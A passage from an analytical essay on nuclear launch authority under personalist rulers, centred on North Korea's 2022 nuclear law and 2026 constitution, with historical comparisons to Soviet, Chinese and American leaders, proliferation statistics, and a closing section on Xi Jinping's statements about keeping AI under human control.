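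The 2013 law allowed nuclear weapons only for retaliation or for repelling an invasion, according to the news site CounterVortex. An invader might use only conventional weapons, so this already allowed North Korea to use nuclear weapons first. The 2022 law went much further by letting Kim use them if he judges that an enemy is about to use weapons of mass destruction, or to attack the leadership or the nuclear command by any means. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport 2022) quotes another case, a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that is "judged to be on the horizon". Kim may also use nuclear weapons for "taking the initiative in war", or in a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or its people. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, points out in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that this last case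 could include a crisis with purely domestic causes.

Under the most famous clause of the 2022 law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan "decided in advance". The law also set up a state nuclear forces command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to "assist" him in making and carrying out decisions about nuclear weapons.

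North Korea's assembly amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. The South Korean government released a text in May, and *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published its own text in November. The constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new wording side by side. The 2023 version gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the new version, Article 89 adds that he commands the nuclear forces and may delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute's commentary once says that he "should" delegate it, but its own translation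 has "may", as does Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the official text, *朝鮮首次公佈新憲法，承認存在朝韓兩個國家* (2026). "May" allows Kim never to delegate that authority.

Some news reports confused the constitution with the 2022 law. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* places the automatic strike in the constitution, and DW reported in May 2026 that North Korea had just written it into law. The historian Andrei Lankov calls the killing of Iran's leaders "the wake-up call" in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*.

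The 2026 Iran war cannot have prompted the automatic clause, which is more than three years older. It may have prompted the power to delegate, but the timing is uncertain. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the new constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions of the assembly, so Kim may have added this power at any time between late 2023 and March 2026.

### Trusting officers or trusting luck

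Any state with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever its leader gives the order and never otherwise. These aims conflict because most measures that prevent an unauthorised launch also make an authorised one slower or less certain. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. An American president also has sole authority to order a launch, but the law names who would inherit that authority.

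The dilemma is worse for a personalist ruler, who has to fear his own officers as well as a foreign attack. He can guard against disloyal officers by replacing his generals often, which Kim has done much more than his father or grandfather did. He can also store warheads away from the missiles, put the two under separate chains of command and keep the codes to himself. But if he alone holds the codes, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by killing him or cutting his communications.

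He can guard against that by letting other people fire the weapons, but they might use them without his approval, or use their control of them to bargain with him. A named successor would also have a reason to want him dead. 38 North's study sets out five possible arrangements, each with its own weakness:

- Under an automatic system, Kim prepares the order in advance and his forces carry it out if he is killed or cut off. He keeps sole authority, but the plan is rigid and might fail under the stress of war.
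- Under devolution, authority passes down a line of succession. The successor must know the war plans and stay somewhere else, and might decide to save himself instead of retaliating.
- Under delegation, Kim orders a strike and officers decide how to carry it out. He may give the order too late, or so early that he can no longer end the crisis.
- Under pre-delegation, officers who had lost contact with Kim might misjudge the situation, and he would be admitting that other people can make the decision.
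- In a hybrid system, selected short-range units have some of this freedom, while Kim keeps strict control of the long-range missiles.

Short-range weapons make the problem harder. In February 2026 North Korea showed off 50 new launchers for 600 mm rockets that can carry nuclear warheads. Robert Kelly, a political scientist in South Korea, argues that such weapons could be unusable in a war that isolated Pyongyang, unless Kim had taken the risk of giving frontline commanders the authority to fire them. Khrushchev faced the same problem with his tactical weapons in Cuba, where only the commanders' obedience kept the weapons from being fired.

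### How many weapons Kim has to control

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads, up from 50 a year earlier, and has material for at least 30 more. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that it has 60 to 100 weapons and produces enough material each year for another 7 to 18. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reports a think tank's much higher estimate.

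The estimates differ so much mainly because of uranium. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 40 kg of plutonium, enough for perhaps ten bombs, so larger estimates depend mostly on enriched uranium. SIPRI's high estimate of the capacity of the Yongbyon enrichment plant is twice its low one, and it believes there is at least one other plant. Inspectors have not been inside the country since 2009. Monitoring from abroad, they reported in March 2026 that enrichment was continuing at Yongbyon and at a second site, Kangson, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*.

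A larger arsenal makes it more likely that some weapons would survive an attack, but that doesn't help if the only person who can order their use is dead. A larger arsenal also increases the number of officers Kim has to trust.

SIPRI counts all 60 warheads as stored, with none on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The 2022 law requires the weapons to be ready for launch "in any conditions and circumstances". If SIPRI is right, North Korea does not follow its own law in peacetime, and it could not strike immediately unless Kim had already sent the warheads to the missile units. Storing them would make sense for a ruler who fears his officers, but outsiders have little direct evidence of where the warheads are.

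### Three meanings of "automatic"

If the clause describes real pre-delegation, Kim has already told someone they may decide to fire if they lose contact with him. The Institute for the Study of War comes closest to this view. It argues that crews of mobile launchers hidden in remote areas could lose contact with Pyongyang, and that the constitution is a step towards letting them fight on. But it also says it is unclear whether Kim is willing to delegate in practice. He could have the power to delegate without using it, and Article 89 mentions only the command organisation, a body of Kim's appointees, and not missile crews.

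The clause may instead describe a prepared plan, in which Kim has already made the decision and somebody only has to trigger it. 38 North's 2022 study favours this interpretation. According to the study, the order would probably be to launch whatever weapons are available at targets chosen beforehand, and surviving leaders would not reconsider it. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggests that a senior party official might have to confirm Kim's death, which would then release the weapons.

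Lee thinks reading the clause as pre-delegation would be "excessive". He expects North Korea to eventually try to build something like Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to launch a rocket that would transmit firing orders to surviving missiles. By most accounts, Perimeter still relied on a few officers in a bunker to take the last step.

In practice, a prepared plan can be hard to distinguish from pre-delegation. If Panda's official only has to confirm that Kim is dead, he is carrying out Kim's order. But if he must also decide whether an enemy killed Kim, and which one, he has a good deal of authority over the launch.

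The automatic strike may also be a public threat with little preparation behind it. Jun expects the command organisation's role to be "very nominal", and 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) calls the constitution's nuclear provisions "more political than practical". An empty threat would require almost nothing of Kim, and South Korea could not safely test it. But it would stop protecting him if foreign intelligence agencies discovered it was empty, so he has a reason to make real preparations.

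A prepared plan seems the most likely of the three, because it addresses Kim's fear of decapitation without letting anyone else start a nuclear war while he is alive and in contact. But the case for it is a little weaker than it was in 2022. 38 North's study relied partly on the law containing nothing to suggest that launch authority could pass to anyone else, and Article 89 now allows this. *Quick Take* argues that delegated authority has probably existed for years and that Article 89 just makes it public.

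### Evidence that would settle it

Only intelligence agencies, if anyone, can see most of the evidence that could distinguish between these interpretations. Pre-delegation is useless unless the units have warheads and can fire them without a code from Pyongyang. If North Korea moved warheads to missile bases in peacetime, without locks that needed such a code, that would be strong evidence of pre-delegation.

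A prepared plan needs a second command post, backup transmitters and someone to send the order. That person cannot be with Kim when a bomb lands, so a senior official who always stayed away from him during crises would be a clue. If intelligence agencies looked hard for such arrangements and found none, the threat would start to look empty.

Han describes simulated tactical nuclear strikes in which North Korean forces practise command, the authentication of orders and the handling of warheads. These exercises fit all three interpretations, because crews need the same skills to carry out Kim's orders while he is alive. An exercise in which the crews had to act without Kim would tell us much more, and so would a defector from a missile unit who knew whether its commander had sealed orders.

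### Mistaking silence for an attack

Officers could lose contact with Kim because of a power cut, a broken cable, jamming or a cyberattack. The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of touch with Moscow when he reportedly concluded that war might have started. Lee notes that North Korea has a weak early warning system, so its officers would have few ways to check whether war had begun.

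Suppose that in each crisis there is a 2 percent chance that they mistake lost contact for an attack. Over ten crises, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The 2 percent is made up, and real crises are not independent, but the example shows how a small risk grows when a country has crises as often as North Korea does.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what "automatic" means. If nobody checks, every false alarm leads to a nuclear strike. If an official has to confirm the attack and catches nine false alarms out of ten, the risk of a mistaken strike falls to 0.2 percent per crisis, or about 2 percent over ten crises. But an official careful enough to catch false alarms might also hesitate after a real attack, and an enemy who expected this would have less to fear from killing Kim.

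South Korea's war plans make such mistakes more likely. Its Kill Chain strategy calls for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack seems imminent. Kim's law allows him to strike if an attack on the leadership seems imminent. In a crisis, each side could mistake the other's precautions for the start of an attack, and would have a reason to strike first.

Kim may not get good information about any of this. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher at SIPRI, warns that we can no longer assume that authoritarian leaders "will receive accurate data during nuclear crises".

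### What Kim fears and what he leaves out

The laws are better evidence of Kim's fears than of his procedures. The 2022 law mentions attacks on the leadership and the command system several times, and Kim named Kill Chain as a justification for his weapons in his speech about the law. He had good reason to worry, because the Trump administration had reviewed plans for a decapitation strike in 2017, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward cited in the Business Standard.

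The 2026 constitution may also reflect a fear of rivals at home. Oh (2026), in *Consolidating Kim's Rule*, says it gave Kim a veto over the assembly's laws, let him dismiss the premier between sessions, and ended the assembly's power to recall him. The assembly was never likely to use that power, but Kim may have worried that somebody might use it one day, or he may just have wanted the constitution to match how he already ruled.

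Kim has several reasons to publish rules he does not follow. He wants South Korea and the United States to believe that killing him would not save them. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022) suggests that he may also have wanted to reassure China and Russia that he was managing his weapons responsibly. Davenport notes that the legislature that passed the 2022 law is largely symbolic, and that the law is unlikely to stop Kim from changing the policy. In the same law, North Korea promises not to share nuclear technology, although it has helped other countries with illicit nuclear activities. Even if the law described the real procedure in September 2022, Kim could have changed that procedure by secret order the next day.

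The published rules leave out some of the most important details. Outsiders do not know who belongs to the command organisation, how long a silence would count as danger, who could cancel the strike if Kim turned out to be alive, or who would negotiate afterwards. Nehru had warned Mao that a nuclear war might leave no government able to make peace. A truly automatic plan would make this more likely, because it would start a nuclear war just when nobody in North Korea had clear authority to end it.

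## Comparison with other nuclear leaders and with larger samples

If personal power made Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims take nuclear risks, leaders with less personal power should have taken fewer. The fairest comparison is with other leaders of the same country, because the geography, the ideology and many of the enemies stay the same. American presidents are harder to compare, because they had to worry about voters and a free press but also had far more weapons. Statistical studies cover many more regimes, but they mostly measure which ones seek nuclear weapons and which start conflicts, not which would use nuclear weapons.

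### The Soviet Union under Brezhnev

After removing Khrushchev in October 1964, his colleagues agreed that one man should no longer lead both the party and the government. Leonid Brezhnev took over the party and Alexei Kosygin became premier. Brezhnev was clearly the senior figure by the early 1970s, but he usually sought the Politburo's agreement before making a major decision. He kept his post until he died in 1982.

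Leonid Brezhnev never tried anything like Khrushchev's move into Cuba. In 1972 he signed agreements with President Nixon that limited missile defences and long-range missiles. General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the Soviet General Staff, told American interviewers about an exercise that same year in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said that Brezhnev's hand shook and that he kept asking the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

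Brezhnev's most dangerous confrontation with the United States came in October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own, and the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, recalled that the defence minister wanted to mobilise troops in reply, while Kosygin thought Egypt and Syria were not worth a war with the United States. Brezhnev suggested not responding to the alert, and the Politburo agreed. His letter had been a gamble, but the Politburo argued openly about what to do next and chose the cautious option.

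But shared leadership did not stop the Soviet Union from making nuclear threats. Brezhnev and his colleagues were in charge in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, adds that the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days during the border fighting that March. A government may raise its alert level to prepare a launch, frighten the enemy or protect its missiles from attack, and the enemy can't easily tell which.

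They also expanded the Soviet arsenal from about 5,000 warheads to more than 30,000, and secretly enlarged a germ weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Khrushchev had been able to turn his own idea into missiles in Cuba within months. Such sudden gambles were rarer under Brezhnev, but the generals and the arms industry got most of what they asked for.

The committee does not explain all of Brezhnev's caution. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, so he did not need a scheme like Khrushchev's Cuban plan to close a gap, and he had seen that plan fail. Khrushchev might also have been calmer if he had had as many missiles as Brezhnev.

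### China under Deng and Xi

Deng Xiaoping, who dominated Chinese politics from 1978, had great personal authority but had to take account of other party elders. He told officials to put the economy ahead of the armed forces. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) describes how China then accepted limits on the size of its arsenal and chose not to deploy the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly through radiation.

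Deng was less restrained with conventional forces. In February 1979 he invaded Vietnam, which had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union three months earlier. He put troops along the Soviet border on alert and moved civilians away from it in case Moscow retaliated. Moscow did not attack, and he withdrew from Vietnam within about a month. A leader can evidently keep a small arsenal and still take a serious risk with a nuclear power.

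Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, has more power than Deng's other successors had, and he has been expanding China's nuclear arsenal quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports SIPRI's figure of 620. Both figures are more than twice the 2019 number, and the US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

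Zhao thinks the build-up could not have happened without Xi's personal intervention. Within weeks of taking office, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used about it. He made it a full military service in 2015, and in March 2021 he told the armed forces to "accelerate" their work on strategic weapons. Many Chinese nuclear experts had not expected the build-up. When foreign researchers revealed that China was building three large fields of missile silos, state media said the silos were windmills, and many Chinese security experts dismissed the reports as Western disinformation.

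Experts held a modest debate around 2016 about whether China needed a bigger arsenal, but Xi's interest in one made the debate irrelevant. Zhao compares this with the Zero COVID policy, which public health experts could not question because Xi had endorsed it. Officials who have to prove their loyalty also tend to go further than the leader asks. The missile force now uses slogans about winning wars, although there is little sign that anyone has worked out what winning a nuclear war would mean.

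Greater wealth does not seem enough to explain China's nuclear build-up under Xi. Mao could not have afforded 600 warheads, while CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a defence consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. But China's economy had already grown roughly eightfold between 1990 and 2012 under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who built far fewer warheads than they could have paid for. They did not begin a large build-up even after President Bush pulled out of the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

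*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) offers a third explanation. Using Chinese sources, Zhang argues that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized the arsenal according to whom they saw as their main adversary. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and they now face a richer and better-armed United States. Zhao agrees that Xi fears the United States, but doubts that specific American weapons explain the build-up. He argues that if American missile defences were China's main worry, hundreds of silos would be an expensive response, and China would have every reason to blame the United States publicly instead of denying that it was building much.

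Mao had the power to order a large arsenal but couldn't fund it, while Hu had the money but shared power. Xi has both money and power, which fits the idea that the build-up needed both. But relations with the United States also became much worse during Xi's rule, which could also explain the build-up. According to Zhao, Xi prepared for this hostility early, and his repression at home and assertiveness abroad then helped cause it, so the two explanations are not entirely separate.

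The Soviet and American arsenals also grew much faster in the Cold War than China's is growing now, under leaders with less personal control than Xi, so a build-up doesn't require concentrated power. Xi's concentrated power probably explains why China's build-up has been fast and secret, and why so few people objected, better than it explains why China wanted more weapons at all. A build-up also poses a different kind of risk from a crisis, and Xi has not yet faced a crisis like those of 1962 or 1969.

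### Eisenhower's threats and advance permission

Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953 to 1961, made nuclear threats a regular part of American policy. In the spring of 1953 his government hinted that it might use nuclear weapons if the talks to end the Korean War failed. The war ended in July, and Eisenhower believed the threats had worked, though Stalin's death in March probably did more to end it. During the first Taiwan crisis, in March 1955, he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

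American institutions did little to restrain Eisenhower. Congress had voted almost unanimously in January 1955 to let him use force to defend Taiwan. The head of the army objected that the small offshore islands were not worth defending, and the British objected too. Eisenhower was more careful than he sounded. When Mao shelled Jinmen again in 1958, American commanders planned to use nuclear weapons early, but he insisted that they be ready to fight with conventional weapons first.

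By the end of 1959 Eisenhower had also given a few of his most senior commanders written permission to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked and they had no time to reach him. He worried that somebody might misuse this pre-delegated authority, but he worried more that a surprise attack on Washington would leave nobody to give the order. Kim Jong Un's 2022 law addresses the same danger, though Kim publicizes it to frighten his enemies, whereas Eisenhower kept his arrangement secret.

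In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let commanders keep that authority, though he later ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1962 Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, did not sign an order that would have given General Pliev similar authority in Cuba. On paper, an elected president gave his commanders more freedom to use nuclear weapons than the Soviet leadership did.

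### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. He approved the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the secret campaign against Castro that followed. His public warning in September 1962 then made it hard for him to quietly accept Soviet missiles on the island.

When Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba on 16 October, he leaned towards bombing them. He spent most of the next week listening to his advisers argue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes and an invasion, and General Curtis LeMay told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade. On 27 October, when Soviet forces shot down an American plane, he decided not to hit back at once, and that evening he secretly offered to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

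The clearest contrast with Khrushchev is that nobody who disagreed with Kennedy risked prison, and the delay before he acted gave him time to change his mind. When Khrushchev proposed his plan in May, only Mikoyan seriously objected, and a few days later everyone voted for it. But Kennedy's advisers could not force him to be cautious, and many of them wanted him to attack. He kept the offer about Turkey from most of them because he expected trouble if it became known.

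Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If Kennedy believed that, he accepted a far higher risk than the 5 percent Khrushchev had mentioned to the Presidium over Berlin. Taking a one-in-three chance twice would make war more likely than not. But the figure is second-hand, and Kennedy may have exaggerated it. He was also choosing among dangerous options after the missiles had arrived in Cuba, while Khrushchev had been free not to send them.

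Democracy also gave Kennedy a reason to take risks. During the crisis, his brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he had done nothing, and the president agreed. Hein Goemans's argument about dictators who fear removal seems to apply also to a president with an election three weeks away.

### Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert around the world without telling the public, Congress or his allies. He hoped to seem angry and unpredictable enough to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. His aide H. R. Haldeman later wrote that Nixon called this the "madman theory". Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the alert from declassified records, write that bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north late that month and that the commanders did not know why.

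Nixon's alert had no visible effect on the war in Vietnam. It was also badly timed, because on 18 October, while it was under way, Lin Biao put China's missile force on alert in expectation of a Soviet attack. Soviet leaders therefore faced unexplained preparations by both of their nuclear enemies, and could have concluded that the two were working together. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, reportedly had doubts about the alert but carried it out. The case is evidence against the view that elections prevent such risky decisions, because the people who might have objected did not know about the alert.

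### Who can stop an American president

American presidents have sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to do so would normally talk to senior advisers, choose from a list of prepared plans, and prove his identity with a code that he carries on a card. Officers at the Pentagon would then send the order to the launch crews, and the first land-based missiles could be in the air about five minutes later. The order does not need approval from the defence secretary, a court or a committee of Congress. Officers should refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was illegal.

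In August 1974, during Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check any unusual orders with him first, though he had no clear legal authority to do so. Presidents also don't always make the decisions that could lead to a launch. When the United States raised its alert level in October 1973, Nixon seems to have been asleep, and his advisers acted without him.

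The United States still counts as institutionalised rule, because Congress can refuse a president money, investigate him or impeach him, and voters can remove him. But these checks take weeks or years, so during the few minutes of a launch decision a president is almost as free as Kim Jong Un.

| Leader | Gamble | Dissent heard | Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, 1958 | Shelled Jinmen | Almost none on record | Told gunners not to fire at Americans | Left the islands to Chiang; alarmed Khrushchev |
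| Khrushchev, 1962 | Sent missiles to Cuba secretly | Mikoyan, who then voted for the plan | Turned ships back; banned nuclear use without orders | Withdrew the missiles for American concessions |
| Kim Il Sung, 1969 | Shot down an American plane | None known | No second attack | The Americans did not retaliate |
| Kim Jong Un, 2017 | Tested missiles and threatened Guam | None known | Suspended the Guam plan | Summits without a lasting agreement |
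| Brezhnev, 1973 | Threatened to send troops to Egypt | Open argument in the Politburo | Ignored the American alert | The crisis faded within days |
| Deng, 1979 | Invaded a Soviet ally | Reported doubts among senior colleagues | Withdrew after about a month | The Soviet Union stayed out |
| Eisenhower, 1955 | Threatened nuclear war over small islands | The head of the army; Britain | Gave no order to attack | China stopped shelling and offered talks |
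| Kennedy, 1962 | Blockaded Cuba | A week of argument, much of it for attacking | Did not answer the loss of a plane | The missiles left; he gave up those in Turkey |
| Nixon, 1969 | Staged a secret nuclear alert | Laird's reported doubts | Kept it to a show of force | No visible effect |

Every leader in the table gambled and also held back at some point, whatever the political system. The column on dissent varies most, but it also has the worst evidence, because people who fear a leader leave few records of disagreement. The column on restraint was bound to look reassuring, since none of these crises ended in nuclear war.

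### Who seeks the bomb

Statistical studies avoid the problem of hand-picked crises by including every country with available data. In the 2012 draft of their article, Way and Weeks looked at which regimes were trying to build nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009. Researchers disagree about when some programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates. On the first list, personalist regimes were seeking the bomb in 5.4 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.7 percent for all other regimes. On the second, the figures were 7 and 2.1 percent.

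These regimes might differ in other ways, so Way and Weeks used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. They controlled for military and economic resources, wealth and the number of neighbouring countries. They counted neighbours rather than past conflicts because personalist leaders start more conflicts, and controlling for past conflicts could distort the estimated effect of personalism. In the models limited to countries with large enough economies, the odds of seeking the bomb were about five or six times higher for personalist regimes.

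Part of that gap could come from incompetence, since a regime that spends thirty years failing to build a bomb adds thirty years to the count. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In one version, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as others to start one in a given year. But there were only 15 or 17 starts in the period, and some of these results were statistically weak. In the published article of 2014, Way and Weeks keep their main conclusion that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue the bomb. They attribute this to fear for the regime's survival and a lack of people who can say no.

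Mao and Kim Il Sung fit this well, although Mao counts as personalist only in some classifications. Khrushchev isn't relevant to it, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb when he took power.

### Former rebels

Mao and Kim Il Sung had also both been guerrillas. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, argue that this experience matters more than the type of regime. They reason that someone who has fought to overthrow a government knows how easily one can fall, distrusts allies' promises of protection and is used to danger. Their examples include Mao, who complained in 1958 that other countries would not take China seriously while it lacked the bomb.

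They tested the idea on 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. In their main model, a former rebel has nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for other leaders. Both figures are higher because they are for a leader who has not yet gone any time without a programme. The raw figures for the 1980s are lower, at 8.4 and 2.2 percent, but the gap is still large.

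When Fuhrmann and Horowitz put both explanations into one model, having been a rebel multiplied the odds by about seven, and personalist rule by about three. The estimate for personalist rule was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. Some of the apparent effect of personalist rule may therefore come from the kind of person who sets up such a regime. The rebels also include elected leaders, such as Israel's David Ben-Gurion and several French prime ministers who had resisted the German occupation.

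But a rebel past cannot fully explain North Korea's nuclear program. Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un tested the bombs, and both inherited power without fighting for it.

### Why some dictators fail to build it

Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe a "personalist paradox" in which personalist leaders are more likely to want nuclear weapons but less likely to build them, because they have weakened the institutions that a large scientific project needs. Leaders who do build them may be more likely to use them through accident, bad decisions or emotion.

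Narang and Sagan add that only personalist dictatorships have tried to build the bomb after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This claim depends on how one classifies regimes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz list Iran, which had signed the treaty, as pursuing the bomb in the 1990s, but Way and Weeks do not count it as personalist.

The best evidence for the first half of the paradox comes from Iraq and Libya. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) used archives and interviews to study the two countries' programmes. In 1985 Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law ran that agency, and Saddam put him in charge of them.

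Libya did worse. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s. His scientists worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium throughout the 1980s without results, and sand clogged the pipes of their research reactor. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), also by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that some staff skipped work because of the commute. Neither dictator micromanaged his scientists. Saddam knew his were hiding things from him, but he had no institution that could check.

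Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would still probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. The invasion was a gamble that Saddam was free to take, and it ruined his nuclear programme.

Mao and the Kims are exceptions to the paradox because they did get the bomb. The most likely reason is that they ruled through large communist parties and working bureaucracies and, unlike Gaddafi, did not dismantle them. Mao purged his weapons scientists, but only after the first successful tests. Still, all of these leaders had trouble getting honest information. Iraqi scientists hid their delays from Saddam, and a Soviet marshal assured Khrushchev that palm trees would conceal his missiles. Zhao mentions recent reports of Chinese missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open, which he attributes to corruption or possibly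 to the pressure to build quickly.

### Starting fights without the bomb

*When personalism matters* (*Cooperation and Conflict*, 2024) covers states with nuclear latency, meaning that they can enrich uranium or extract plutonium but have no nuclear weapons. The leader of such a state might feel safer starting a conflict if his enemies worry that he could soon build a bomb. The study applies logistic regression to pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 to estimate which country was the first to threaten or use force.

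Nuclear latency raised the chance that a typical state would start a conflict with a given other state in a given year by 40 percent, but only from about 0.015 percent to 0.021 percent. The effect grew with the leader's personal power, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and was statistically significant only above about 0.66, and then only at the looser 10 percent level. In one of the study's checks, it narrowly missed that level too.

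Personalist states were also more likely to have latency, with a chance of about 10 percent a year compared with 5 percent for other states. North Korea under Kim Jong Il before 2006 is the kind of case the theory describes. But most of the conflicts in such data are minor, and North Korea seized the Pueblo and shot down the EC-121 long before it could have built a bomb. It relied instead on a large army and its Soviet and Chinese allies for protection.

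### Weakness, threat and three different outcomes

Military weakness may explain as much about the three cases as personal power does. Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims all faced a much stronger United States, and a weak state has more reason to bluff, hide its actions and gamble on a shortcut. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba fits this, and Soviet behaviour became steadier once the country had caught up under Brezhnev. But weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because Eisenhower and Kennedy took serious risks even though they had far more weapons than their opponents.

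The effect of an external threat is harder to separate from the effect of the leader. Mao had good reason to fear the Americans in 1950 and the Soviets in 1969, but his forces had ambushed the Soviet border guards first. The Kims have faced a real danger of American attack and have repeatedly made it worse. Ignoring the threat would therefore exaggerate the leader's responsibility, but treating it as independent of his actions would understate it.

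The statistics are also weak evidence about nuclear war itself, because seeking nuclear weapons, threatening to use them and using them are different decisions. A leader who wants the bomb mainly to deter attack may obstruct inspectors, but he won't necessarily use the bomb. Way and Weeks drop a country from their main analysis once it has the bomb, so their results cannot show how its leader behaves afterwards.

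Leaders of many kinds of government have made nuclear threats, including Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Brezhnev, and these threats don't seem to work especially well. Political scientists examined more than 200 explicit demands backed by threats and found that states with nuclear weapons got their way no more often than states without them. Narang and Sagan point out that India, a democracy, became the first nuclear state to bomb another's undisputed territory when it attacked Pakistan in 2019.

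Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. Harry Truman, an American president with a working cabinet and a Congress, dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when Japan had none to use in return. No statistical method can estimate from one case how regime type affects nuclear use. Khrushchev probably came closer than anyone else to causing a second nuclear war, but he would not appear in a study of leaders who sought the bomb, because the Soviet Union had already built it under Stalin.

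## What today's autocratic leaders say and do about AI catastrophe

Xi Jinping talks about the dangers of AI fairly often, Vladimir Putin has done so occasionally, and Kim Jong Un apparently never has. Outsiders have nothing like Malin's notes for these three leaders. They have only the speeches, official summaries of meetings, technical guidelines and state media reports of weapons tests that the governments chose to publish. These show what the leaders want others to believe and some of what they have ordered, but reveal very little about what they privately fear.

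### Xi on keeping AI under control

On 25 April 2025 China's Politburo held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted officials to write laws and ethical rules faster, and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". But most of his remarks were about catching up with the United States in chips, software and talent.

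He also used "controllable" in a second sense when he asked for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable". In Chinese policy, that phrase usually means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Readers of a translation could easily mistake a worry about American export controls for a worry about AI escaping its operators.

Xi's other phrase, that AI must always remain under human control, is clearer. His government has used it since he launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He said it to Trump at the White House in September 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), and again in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

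He discussed the subject at more length in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai that July, published as Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He asks how people should get along with "thinking machines", and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He calls for the same monitoring and emergency systems as in April 2025. He does not explain how people might lose control of AI, how likely this is, or what China would give up to prevent it. Right after the passage on human control, he objects to "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology.

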